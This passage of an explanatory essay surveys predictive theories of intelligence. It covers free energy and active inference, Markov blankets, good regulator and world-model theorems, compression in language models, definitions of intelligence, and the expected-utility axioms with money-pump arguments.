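With two hidden states, using Bayes's rule directly would be easier. But the rule requires adding up probabilities over every hidden state, and Levine points out that this takes far too much computation when there are very many. An agent can lower its free energy without doing that sum. It can also choose from a limited range of beliefs. If our observer could only think "yes", "no" or "fifty-fifty", she would settle on fifty-fifty, which is just 0.08 nats worse than the ideal.

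Free energy is directly connected to the layers in Rao and Ballard's model. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) traces this connection to a 2003 result showing that lowering free energy by approximate inference produces the error terms of predictive coding. In the brightness example, the estimate moves until the weighted errors balance, which is where free energy is lowest.

### Active inference

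The observer can lower her free energy only to 1.35 nats by changing her belief. To get it lower next time, she has to act so that she observes something else. Active inference is the theory that agents choose their actions this way, using the same kind of quantity that governs their beliefs. The theory also describes muscle movements as the result of predictions. On this account, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and the arm rises until the actual sensations match the prediction.

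To choose between actions, an agent needs a goal distribution g, which gives high probabilities to the observations it would like to have. In the version Levine sets out, each policy gets a score called its expected free energy:

(expected value of −ln g(x)) − (information the agent expects to gain about hidden states).

The agent prefers low scores. It therefore favours policies that lead to observations with high goal probabilities and policies that teach it something.

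The drinker who assigns a utility of 1 to coffee, 0.8 to tea and 0 to water can turn these utilities into a goal distribution by raising e to the power of each one and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives about 46% for coffee, 37% for tea and 17% for water. Taking logarithms gives back the original utilities, with the same constant subtracted from each. If the score had no information term, minimising it would be the same as maximising expected utility.

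The information term can change where our observer looks. Suppose she hasn't looked outside yet, and can look at either the ground or a blank wall. She likes both views equally and doesn't mind whether the ground is wet. Looking at the ground would give her about 0.25 nats of information about the rain, and looking at the wall would give her none, so she looks at the ground. She would choose the wall only if its goal probability were at least 1.28 times that of each view of the ground, wet or dry.

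An ordinary utility maximiser would look at the ground only if knowing about the rain might help with a later decision, such as whether to take an umbrella. Working that out requires planning ahead. Levine notes that valuing information directly is a substitute that takes less computation. However, an agent that does this will also collect facts it never uses.

Adding this term also makes the scale of the utilities matter, because it sets the rate at which the agent trades its preferences for information. Multiplying an ordinary utility function by 2 changes none of the agent's choices. With the added term, doubling the utilities of the drinks changes the probabilities to 55%, 37% and 7%, and the drinker becomes less willing to give up coffee for information.

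### The dark room

If agents want to avoid surprise, why don't they stay in a dark, silent room, where little would surprise them? Friston, Thornton and Clark debate this in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (2012), written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

Friston, the physicist, replies that surprise depends on the agent's model. Suppose a person's model assigns a probability of 0.0499 to each of 20 ordinary scenes and 0.002 to total darkness. The surprise is about 3 nats for each ordinary scene and 6.2 for darkness. The input in the dark room never varies, but this person finds every moment of it surprising and will leave. Some cave animals live in the dark, and Friston thinks we should expect this because evolution has given them different models.

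This answers the objection as it stands, but it raises another one, because people learn. After a month in the dark room, anyone with a good predictive model would expect to see darkness, and then nothing would make them leave. The reply works only if some expectations stay the same despite the evidence.

If the creature that expects its body temperature to be 37°C has had a fever of 39°C all day, a good forecaster would now predict 39°C. But the creature has to keep "expecting" 37°C, however often this turns out to be false, and act to bring its temperature down. This expectation makes sense only as a goal, since it would be a mistake as a forecast.

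The mathematics of active inference reflects this difference. Levine's version has one distribution for what the agent predicts and another for what it prefers, and he notes that an agent that used its predictions as goals would head for the dark room. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* likewise finds that the minimum of free energy depends on whether the agent has preferences. An agent without them just ends up with an accurate picture of its surroundings, while an agent with them seeks out particular observations.

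So the reply brings utility back under another name. The number 37 came from evolution, not from learning to predict, and it serves the same function as a utility. Supporters can fairly say that they have put beliefs and preferences on a common scale and given a reason for curiosity. But their theory describes how an agent with goals might work, and it doesn't show that prediction alone can replace goals.

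The translation is also limited because, in Levine's version, the goal distribution covers only observations. A parent who wants her children to be safe would not accept convincing but false evidence that they are. To represent her preference, the theory would have to assign goal probabilities to states of the world that she may never observe.

### Can any observation count against the principle?

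The free-energy principle is the claim that everything that persists behaves as if it were predicting. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* states that anything that physically exists "looks as if it infers" the properties of its environment. Critics object that no observation could refute the principle.

Thornton, the information theorist in the dark-room debate, illustrates the complaint with four robots that film football matches. All four minimise surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears in the picture, one robot moves about for a sharper view and crashes into a barrier. Another treats blobs as normal and does nothing. A third treats plain areas of colour as improbable, so it wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The last recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Whatever a robot does, we can find a model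 under which its behaviour reduces surprise.

Friston answers that only one of these models will have the lowest average surprise in a given environment, and that evolution, or the robots' designer, will select it. Clark, the philosopher, objects that many species live in the same wood, each adapted to it in a different way, and it is hard to see why one would be the best. If the answer is that each is good at surviving, then "low surprise" seems to have become another term for fitness. Friston compares the principle to natural selection and agrees that the principle contains a deliberate tautology, since creatures that stay in unsurprising states are in those states often. But he says it also explains how they stay there, which is by perceiving.

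Defenders often compare the free-energy principle with the principle of least action in physics, which states that moving objects follow paths that minimise (or sometimes only make stationary) a quantity called action. *Thoughts on the Falsifiability of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) explains that physicists apply least action by first choosing a formula called a Lagrangian, from which they can derive the laws of motion. Physicists test a particular Lagrangian rather than the principle by itself.

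The comparison is reasonable, but physicists have found simple Lagrangians that predict the movements of planets with great accuracy. The equivalent for a brain is a specific model of what it expects, which scientists still have to find because the free energy principle doesn't provide one. *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* therefore separates the principle, which it calls an unfalsifiable tautology, from the hypothesis that the cortex and thalamus carry out a calculation involving free energy. The hypothesis could be false, and experiments like Westerberg's help to test hypotheses of that kind. *The Emperor's New Pseudo-Theory* goes further and calls the principle fundamentally unscientific. That seems too harsh if scientists use the principle only as a source of models, but it is a fair warning to anyone who treats one model's success as evidence for the principle.

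### Markov blankets

Friston's argument requires dividing a system from its environment, which he does with Markov blankets. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 as a tool for calculating with probabilities. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) explains it with a burglar alarm. A burglar or a cat can cause movement in a house. Movement or a power surge can set off the alarm, and if it rings, a neighbour may phone. Once we know about the burglar, the cat, the alarm and the surge, the neighbour's call tells us nothing more about whether something moved, so those four variables are the Markov blanket of the movement.

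This blanket is part of a diagram, not a physical part of the house. But in a 2013 paper, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles and used the same idea to find the boundary of something like a living cell. Others then described real boundaries this way. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) concludes that "any living system is a Markov blanketed system". Bruineberg and colleagues think this confuses a model with the thing it represents. They call blankets in a model "Pearl blankets" and supposed boundaries in the world "Friston blankets", and argue that the good reputation of Pearl blankets does not carry over to Friston blankets.

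They show how much of the soup's boundary came from the modeller's choices. Friston selected the eight most strongly connected particles and counted them as the inside of the system. He then worked out which particles formed their blanket, using only one of the two kinds of force in the simulation. The blanket looks like a cell membrane, but the forces act only over short distances, so it was bound to consist of nearby particles.

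Neurons in the spine can make the leg kick either because the patient decides to kick or because a doctor triggers the knee-jerk reflex with a hammer. The decision and the hammer can both cause the same event, just as movement and the power surge can both cause the alarm, so by the rule for finding blankets, the hammer is part of the blanket of the patient's motor command. If blankets were the real boundaries of agents, the doctor's hammer would be part of the patient's boundary. We could avoid this with a more detailed diagram, but then the boundary would depend on how much detail somebody chose to include.

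Ramstead (2021) replies in *The empire strikes back* that there is only one kind of blanket, which appears in different mathematical settings. He compares it to the number 1, which is the same number in the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and in the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He also denies that the principle makes claims about what really exists. In his view, the principle belongs to physics, scientific models are useful fictions, and blankets are a way of modelling boundaries that researchers can test against data.

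Ramstead's reply makes the principle much easier to defend, but if an organism is only modelled as if it were predicting, the principle can't be used to establish whether the organism contains a predictive model. Bruineberg and colleagues had already called this reading less problematic but also less interesting. They quote an earlier paper in which Ramstead and others described their claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems as "ontological", meaning about what exists. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, prefer a continuum between useful fictions and real boundaries. That is plausible for a cell, whose membrane we can find without statistics, but someone still has to show where a particular blanket lies on the continuum.

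*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) gives counterexamples to a central step of the original mathematical argument and shows that different papers had defined Markov blankets in ways that were not equivalent. Friston and his colleagues have since added conditions. *On Bayesian mechanics* argues that essentially all physical systems have blankets, at least approximately, if they are large enough and their parts are sparsely connected. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions this, at least for the traditional version of the principle.

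Even if Markov blankets were everywhere, that would hardly help settle whether brains are predictive models. In 2020 Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg showed that a Watt governor minimises free energy under a suitable description. The governor controls the speed of a steam engine with a pair of spinning weights, which rise as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve. If the governor counts as predicting, then being able to describe a brain in the same way gives us no reason to think that the brain contains anything more than a governor does.

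*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) makes the same distinction in more technical terms. An observation's surprise can equal the lowest possible free energy even if the physical system does no Bayesian inference. To find out whether a brain does any, researchers need a specific model of its internal activity and interventions that could prove the model wrong. For instance, they could block the signals thought to carry a prediction and see whether the response to an unexpected sound changes as the model implies.

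## Does intelligence require a predictive model, and is one enough?

Experiments on brains can show whether a particular kind of animal predicts. Some theorists have tried to show, more generally, that any sufficiently capable agent must have a predictive model, whatever its body or brain. If they are right, a definition of intelligence based on success would already require a good deal of prediction. That would leave open whether predicting well is enough to make a system intelligent.

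### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who worked on control theory, published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but they proved a much weaker claim than the title. People still treat the title as an established fact. For instance, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, accepts "entirely" that regulation requires internal models, and counts a thermostat as having one.

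In Conant and Ashby's setting, a regulator sees the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Suppose a heating system gives 20°C if it runs on high in cold weather, on low in mild weather and not at all in hot weather. The best regulator matches the heating level to the weather. Sometimes two actions lead to the same outcome in the same state, and a regulator could pick between them at random without making the outcome less predictable. Conant and Ashby exclude such needlessly complicated regulators. The remaining regulators always take the same action in the same state. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) calls each of these a "homomorphic image" of the system, meaning a simplified copy that may merge several states into one but never splits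 a state in two.

However, the copy can leave out everything. In a perfectly insulated room, the best regulator does nothing in any weather, and this definition counts "always do nothing" as a model of the weather. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) adds that the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator, since it excludes needlessly complicated ones. The theorem also assumes that the regulator sees the system's whole state, so the regulator never has to infer or remember anything. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

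*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* replaces it with a result that covers every good regulator, including those with limited senses. An outside observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs that it updates when it senses something. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to an interpretation the observer can choose, not to the regulator alone. We therefore learn no more about what is inside a regulator from this result than we learned about the Watt governor from a similar description.

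John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, proposed a different repair in 2021. His regulator has to store information before its task is set. For example, a woman hears a detailed weather forecast in the morning and can keep only a short note. If her only decision will be whether to take an umbrella, the note can just say "umbrella". But if someone will offer her one of many possible bets on rain that afternoon, and she doesn't know which, she has to write down the probability to do as well as possible on all of them, because some bets are worth taking if the chance of rain is 40% but not if it is 30%. Wentworth showed that when the range of possible tasks is rich enough, the smallest sufficient memory is equivalent to the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives for the state of the system. This is a model in a much more serious sense, and the regulator needs it because its possible tasks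 vary, since no single task would require it.

### Surviving changes in how the world works

A thermostat can keep a room warm without any information about heaters. But Levine points out that if somebody wires it to an air conditioner instead, it will react to the cold by making the room colder. To keep succeeding after changes like this, an agent would need to track what each mechanism does.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this idea into a theorem about causal models. A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, so it gives the probabilities of what would happen if someone changed a variable from outside, as well as the correlations when no one does. They proved that if an agent does well under a large enough set of outside changes, anyone who knows its goal can work out a causal model of the relevant part of its environment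 from its choices.

Levine explains the proof with a choice between two treatments. Suppose an illness has two types that the doctor can't tell apart. Treatment B always cures type 2 and never cures type 1. Treatment A never cures type 2, and it cures type 1 with probability c, which we want to find out. We tell the doctor what share α of the patients have type 1 and watch which treatment she chooses. Treatment A cures a share αc of the patients, and treatment B cures 1 − α. She chooses B when α is small and A when it is large.

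Suppose she switches when α reaches 0.625. The treatments must be equally good at that point, so 0.625 × c = 0.375, and c = 0.6. We can infer from her choices, without asking her, that treatment A cures 60% of type 1 patients.

Our estimate of c is less precise if she makes mistakes. Suppose we know only that her choices lead to at most 5 fewer cures per 100 patients than the best choices would. If the true value of c is 0.6, she could switch anywhere between about 0.59 and 0.66, and our estimate of c could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.68. Richens and Everitt show that the model is exact if the agent always makes the best choice, and that for small losses the error in the model grows in proportion to the loss.

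The full proof repeats this trick many times to find out what causes what. Suppose the hidden variables are an infection and an inflammation. We use the agent's choices to work out the probability of inflammation when something has removed the infection, and again when something has introduced it. If the two probabilities differ, the infection influences the inflammation. Then we test in the same way whether the inflammation influences the infection. If the two are correlated only because a third factor causes both, neither test will show a difference.

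These assumptions are demanding. The agent has to do well under every mixture of simple changes to every relevant variable, which no doctor has had to do. We have to tell the agent what has changed, but this makes the theorem stronger, because unannounced changes are harder to cope with. The agent's decision also can't affect the facts that determine its payoff, just as a diagnosis doesn't affect which illness the patient has. Richens and Everitt think this last condition mostly simplifies the proof. They also have to exclude some finely balanced environments, in which changing a variable makes no difference to the average payoff.

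### Long chains of goals

Most agents affect the world they are trying to predict. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) therefore considers an agent that moves around an environment and can achieve long sequences of goals in it. This setup does not require anyone to alter any mechanisms.

For example, suppose we want to know the chance p that a push will open a sticky door, and we have a robot that knows the building well. We ask it to push the door ten times and to commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If p is 0.7, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so when r is 6 a good robot chooses "more than six". The door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so when r is 7 the robot chooses "at most seven". From this switch we can tell that p is between about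 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes would narrow the range.

Real agents fail more often than the best possible one, which blurs the switch. Richens and colleagues proved that the error in the extracted probability is at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the number of goals the agent can chain together and δ is its failure rate. A failure rate of 0.5 means that it achieves each goal at least half as often as the best possible agent would. With that failure rate and a p of 0.7, the error is at most 0.29 for chains of 11 goals, 0.09 for chains of 101 and 0.03 for chains of 1,001. It shrinks as one over the square root of the number of goals, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes chains about a hundred times as long. But even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can manage long enough chains.

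The bound allows for ignorance about rare events. If a push has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the door, the same agent with chains of 1,001 goals could be wrong by 0.002, twice the actual probability, so it might act as if the door could never break.

Agents that pursue only immediate results don't need a model. Suppose a robot has several keys and one try at opening a lock. It needs to know which key is most likely to work, but not whether that key works 90% of the time or 51%. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of such an agent reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

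They also tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank at about the rate the theorem would suggest.

An agent can achieve any sequence of goals without knowing everything Richens and Everitt's agent must know. Suppose a switch always turns on a light and a fan together. A robot can use the switch for any goal without knowing whether the fan's motor powers the light or the light powers the motor. It would need to know this only if someone cut a wire.

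The 2025 theorem assumes a finite environment whose rules never change and which the agent can see completely. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out fatal accidents and anything like Leike and Hutter's hell. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to work out a model.

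### Where is the model?

Rodney Brooks, who built some of the first robots that navigated without an internal map, argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought an agent could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without explicit representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that nobody can build a general agent this way without facing the difficulty of learning a model. They may be right about the difficulty, but their theorem doesn't refute Brooks, because it concerns only the information in the agent's policy.

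A policy can contain a world model without using it, as Block's enormous table of replies illustrates. Suppose a table listed the best action for every possible history and goal. By the theorem, we could work out the environment's probabilities from the table, so in that sense it contains a world model. But no part of the table represents those probabilities, and it never uses them to plan. The theorem would apply equally to a robot that plans with an explicit map. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown that the policy contains a model, but not how an agent uses it.

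*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for many different things, from video generators to learned simulators. The theorems make it likely, but don't quite prove, that general agents need an internal predictive model. A table with an entry for every history and goal would be too large to store, so a real agent has to produce its choices from something much smaller, and a model of the environment is the obvious candidate. Finding out whether a particular agent has such a model requires looking inside it.

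### Why prediction and compression are linked

Whether a predictive model is enough for intelligence depends partly on how much a system has to know to predict well. Compression is one way to measure this. If a sender and a receiver share a model that gives a symbol the probability p, they can use a code in which that symbol takes about −log₂ p bits, so likelier symbols get shorter codes. The length of the whole message in bits is then almost exactly its total surprisal under the model, which is the sum of −log₂ p over all its symbols.

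Suppose someone wants to send the results of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. On average, the message takes about 469 bits with the correct model, 1,000 bits with a model that treats the coin as fair, and about 3,005 bits with a model that expects tails nine times in ten. A bad enough model is therefore worse than none, since the results can be sent without a model at one bit per toss.

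Levine explains that the basic training of a language model minimises its average surprise at human writing. This is the same as looking for the model that would compress human writing best. A striking demonstration came in 2023 from Grégoire Delétang and colleagues, who used a language model trained mainly on text to compress pictures and speech. It reduced them to 43% and 16% of their original size, better than the standard formats PNG and FLAC. (The comparison ignores the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the files it saved space on.)

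Predicting some texts well requires knowledge of their subject. Suppose a text includes "4,817 × 263 = 1,266,871". A model that predicts only that digits will follow the equals sign needs about 3.3 bits for each of the seven digits, or 23 bits in total, while a model that can multiply needs almost none. Similarly, a model that understood chess would save bits on reports of chess games, and one that could follow an alibi would save some on the last chapter of a detective story.

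Yet this gives a system reason to learn multiplication only as far as multiplication comes up. If one line in a million contains a long product, a model that can't multiply loses 23 bits per million lines, and better spelling might save more. A model can also save most of those 23 bits with a rough method that gets the first and last digits right. Low average surprise is therefore good evidence that a model has learned what often matters in its training data, but weaker evidence that it has learned anything rare.

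### What trained predictors learn

In an early test of this, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network in 2022 to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. Yet they could work out from its internal activity which squares were occupied and by whom. When they changed this activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that would be legal on that board. Richens and Everitt note that this worked even for positions that could not have come up in training. The experiment therefore showed that the network was using this representation, which no theorem about policies could have shown.

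Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2025. They trained a network that accurately predicted the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. They then gave it a little extra training to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravity. But the forces it predicted didn't follow the law, and when the researchers looked for formulas that fit them, they found different, nonsensical ones for different sets of solar systems.

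The network could predict orbits without Newton's law. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can continue an ellipse can predict where a planet will be. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in Othello. When a network reconstructed the board wrongly, its board often allowed the same moves as the real one, which is all that matters for predicting legal moves.

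Their test isn't conclusive, because a network might contain the relevant information in a form that a little extra training doesn't exploit. In 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues showed that the failure also depended on the network's design and training. They let it treat positions as continuous quantities and trained it with some noise, after which it learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, its internal activity represented the forces instead. A network given a long stretch of an orbit can fit a curve to it, but one given only the last few positions needs something more like Newton's law. Liu and colleagues chose that restriction with the right answer in mind, so it remains unclear whether a network would find the law unaided. Still, their results show that networks with quite different knowledge can predict accurately.

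Today's AI assistants are poor evidence on whether prediction is enough for intelligence, because companies train them in other ways too. Levine lists several later stages, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and satisfy people's preferences, shape its personality, and reward it for correct answers in mathematics and programming. When such an assistant carries out a long project, we can't tell how much of its success comes from learning to predict text and how much from reward. A model trained only to predict text would be a fairer test.

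More generally, prediction may not be enough because a predictor also needs some way to choose actions. Even with a good model, it can choose badly, as the dogmatic version of AIXI does.

### Intelligence as accurate prediction

Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens nevertheless proposed in 2022 that intelligence is accurate prediction. Chen reports that Gamez took a similar view of AI in 2025. If we treat a system's output as a prediction, and its designers built it for a single goal, then its predictive accuracy is the same as its success. Gamez also pointed out that in many intelligence tests, people continue a sequence of numbers or shapes, which is a kind of prediction.

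Chen doubts that this equivalence holds for systems with several goals, or with goals of their own. His example is two people who both foresee rain, only one of whom takes an umbrella. If intelligence is accurate prediction, they are equally intelligent, even though one gets wet. A weather-forecasting program would also count as intelligent, perhaps more so than either person.

Tjøstheim and Stephens have since moved closer to action themselves. Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, a paper in the journal *Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, describe intelligent behaviour as "adaptive control" in uncertain environments, driven by the reduction of uncertainty. On this account an organism predicts so that it can prepare its body to act and save energy. It also has to adapt what it has learned in general to the details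 of a new situation, which they think bodies help with and language models do badly. (GPT-6 Astra's results in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 count against a strong version of that claim.)

Their definition handles the umbrella better, but it brings in a particular goal. For living things, "adaptive" means likely to survive and reproduce. For artificial systems, Poth and colleagues substitute persisting and replicating or spreading information. A computer virus might therefore do very well, while a brilliant mathematician who neglected her health and had no children would do badly.

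Chen defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He distinguishes spontaneous prediction, which is slow and which we use to plan a journey, from reactive prediction, which is fast and makes us jump out of the way of a truck. He calls the ability to benefit "gainability". It consists of thinking of possible actions, which is where Chen places creativity, and judging how good their results would be.

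The benefit has to come from the prediction, so benefiting by luck doesn't count. The benefit also doesn't have to be selfish. Chen judges the result by what the person values, so someone who works hard for her family can be acting intelligently even if she ends up worse off herself. This standard is more neutral between goals than counting offspring.

The table judges the three definitions by the same seven properties as the earlier proposals.

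| Property | Accurate prediction | Adaptive control through prediction | Prediction and benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with ordinary use | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Exactness | Partly | No | Partly |
| Independence from species and body | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Range | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Independence from arbitrary choices | No | No | No |
| Neutrality between goals | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testability | Yes | Partly | Partly |

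Accurate prediction is the easiest of the three definitions to test, because we can compare a forecast with what happened. But someone still has to decide what the agent should predict. A meteorologist may be much better than a poker player at forecasting storms but much worse at guessing what an opponent will do, so we can't say who is the better predictor overall until we decide how much each kind of prediction counts. All three definitions have this problem, just as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

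Chen's definition has other problems with precision. He doesn't give a formula for combining accuracy with benefit, so we can't compare an excellent forecaster who rarely acts with a mediocre one who makes good use of what she knows. Benefits also depend on luck and resources. If two people foresee a flood equally well but only one has a car, the one with the car will benefit more, but it would be odd to call him more intelligent. Chen could reply that we should compare people in the same circumstances, but someone would still have to choose those circumstances.

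In the umbrella case, the person who leaves hers at home may enjoy walking in the rain, or she may hate carrying things more than getting wet. If either is true, she has used her forecast just as well as the person who takes an umbrella. To tell whether she has made a mistake, we need to know how much she minds each outcome.

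## Must a rational agent maximise a utility function?

A person who leaves her umbrella at home may have made a mistake, or she may hate carrying things. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure preferences like hers by asking which gambles she would accept. They proved that if a person's preferences obey four axioms, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. This kind of result is called a representation theorem.

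Other writers make the much stronger claim that every rational or highly capable agent must maximise expected utility, since any other agent would end up throwing away things it values. The theorem doesn't show this by itself, because it covers only agents who obey the axioms. Showing that anyone should obey them takes a separate argument.

### The axioms

The axioms concern lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. In the table, pX + (1 − p)Y is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise. X ≻ Y means the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means she likes X at least as much as Y. All probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

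| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both) | For any two lotteries, she prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | Her preferences form a consistent ranking |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q | She will risk the worst outcome for a high enough chance of the best, but not for too low a chance |
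| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for every p and Z | Adding the same chance of a third outcome to both sides doesn't change her preference |

Conversely, if an agent violates any of the four axioms, no utility function describes all her preferences between lotteries in this way.

### Building the utility function

Suppose the umbrella's owner can get to work in four ways. From best to worst, she can walk and stay dry with her hands free, walk and stay dry while carrying an umbrella, take the bus, or walk and get soaked. We give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst 0.

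We can place the umbrella on this scale the same way we placed tea between water and coffee. We find the probability p at which she is indifferent between the umbrella and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. If p is 0.8 for the umbrella and 0.5 for the bus, those are their utilities.

Leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. She should therefore take it whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. Someone who hated carrying things might give the umbrella a utility of 0.4, and he should take it only when the chance of rain is above 60%.

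Now suppose that she has left it at home and a friend offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will lend her an umbrella, and if it lands tails, she will take the bus. She is indifferent between the umbrella and an 80% chance of the best outcome, and between the bus and a 50% chance of it. Independence, together with the other axioms, allows us to replace each result with the lottery that she likes equally. Her total chance of the best outcome is then

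(0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.65.

The coin toss is therefore as good for her as a 65% chance of the best outcome and a 35% chance of the worst. If the chance of rain is 30%, she should refuse the toss and walk without an umbrella, because that gives her a 70% chance of the best outcome.

Averaging utilities makes sense because, on this scale, the utility of an outcome is the chance of the best outcome that she would accept in its place, so the average is her overall chance of getting the best outcome. The calculation assumes that only the final probabilities matter to her. If she enjoyed the suspense of a coin toss, we would have to count the suspense as part of the outcome.

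### What the numbers cannot measure

Only the zero and the unit of this scale are conventions. If we gave the worst outcome 10 and the best 60, instead of 0 and 1, we would have to give the umbrella 50 and the bus 35. In general, if U fits her preferences, the only other functions that fit are those of the form aU + b, where a is positive.

The freedom to choose a and b means this method can't measure several things that people often mean by utility. Because the zero is arbitrary, we can't tell whether getting soaked is bad for her or merely less good than the bus. Because the unit is arbitrary, we can't tell how much she cares about any of this compared with somebody else. A man with the same four numbers might hardly care about the weather, and dividing all his utilities by 100 would not change any of his choices. Anyone who wants to add up different people's utilities therefore needs another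 way to put them on a common scale.

The method also can't separate how much she likes an outcome from how she feels about risk. She might give the umbrella 0.8 because carrying it barely bothers her, or because she finds it a nuisance but hates gambling on the weather.

### Acting as if

The theorem shows only that an agent who obeys the axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility. As Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out, this takes no position on the agent's internal structure. We gave the umbrella a utility of 0.8 because its owner was indifferent at 80%, so it would be circular to explain her indifference by pointing to the utility. A lookup machine like Block's could obey all four axioms without calculating anything. The utility in the theorem is therefore a revealed utility, and we would need other evidence to show that it was also an internal one. (Whether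 people obey the axioms even approximately is a question for experiments, which have found many violations.)

### Money pumps

The usual argument for the axioms is that anyone who violates them can lose money for nothing. Suppose a woman prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and would pay a cent to swap any flavour for one she prefers. If she starts with vanilla, a trader can charge her a cent to swap it for strawberry, another to swap that for chocolate, and a third to swap that for vanilla. She then has vanilla again and 3 cents less, and the trader can repeat the swaps.

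This is a money pump. It leads her into a dominated strategy, one that turns out worse than some available alternative in a way she cares about and better in no way. The alternative here was to keep her vanilla and her 3 cents.

The simple pump works only if she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that there will be three offers and that the trading stops if she refuses one. Working backwards, she sees that if she accepted the second offer and got chocolate, she would then pay to swap it for vanilla. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, so she will refuse the second offer. She therefore accepts the first, pays 1 cent, and keeps the strawberry. Philosophers who use money pumps to defend the axioms have had to design more elaborate ones that work even if the agent knows every offer in advance. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) is the most thorough attempt.

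Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. Someone could prefer A to B and B to C but be indifferent between A and C. A comment on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* describes a money pump for this case. The agent starts with C and pays a dollar for B and another for A. She then accepts a dollar to go back to C, because she prefers C with an extra dollar to A, and ends up a dollar poorer than when she started.

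There is a similar money pump for independence. Suppose a man prefers a museum to a film, but prefers a 50% chance of the film to a 50% chance of the museum. He has a museum ticket that is valid only if a coin lands heads. He pays a cent to exchange it for a film ticket with the same condition. If the coin lands heads, he pays another cent to exchange the film for the museum. He ends up with what his first ticket would have given him, minus a cent or two. He too could have avoided this by looking ahead and refusing the first exchange. Green made an early attempt at a stronger argument for independence in 1987, which assumed all the other axioms and which Green claimed offered "only a qualified bolstering".

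No one has found a money pump for continuity. Bales describes the nearest thing to one. Suppose an agent regards some outcome as so terrible that no chance of a benefit could justify any risk of it. It will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller risk. These payments may be unwise, but the agent avoids a risk each time, so it has no guaranteed loss. Bales suggests that we could treat continuity as a simplifying assumption or do without it, since mathematicians have developed models of preference that don't require it.

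### Preferences with gaps

Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley (2023) argues that an agent can also lack a preference without being indifferent, which he calls a preferential gap. Completeness seems the easiest of the axioms to accept because someone who has to choose between two things will choose one of them, and if she has no preference, it seems that she must be indifferent.

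His example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it, just as adding a dollar would break a tie between two piles of ten dollars. But you may still have no preference between the egg with a dollar and the album, even though you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone. No single set of utilities can represent these preferences, because the album would need the same utility as two things whose utilities differ.

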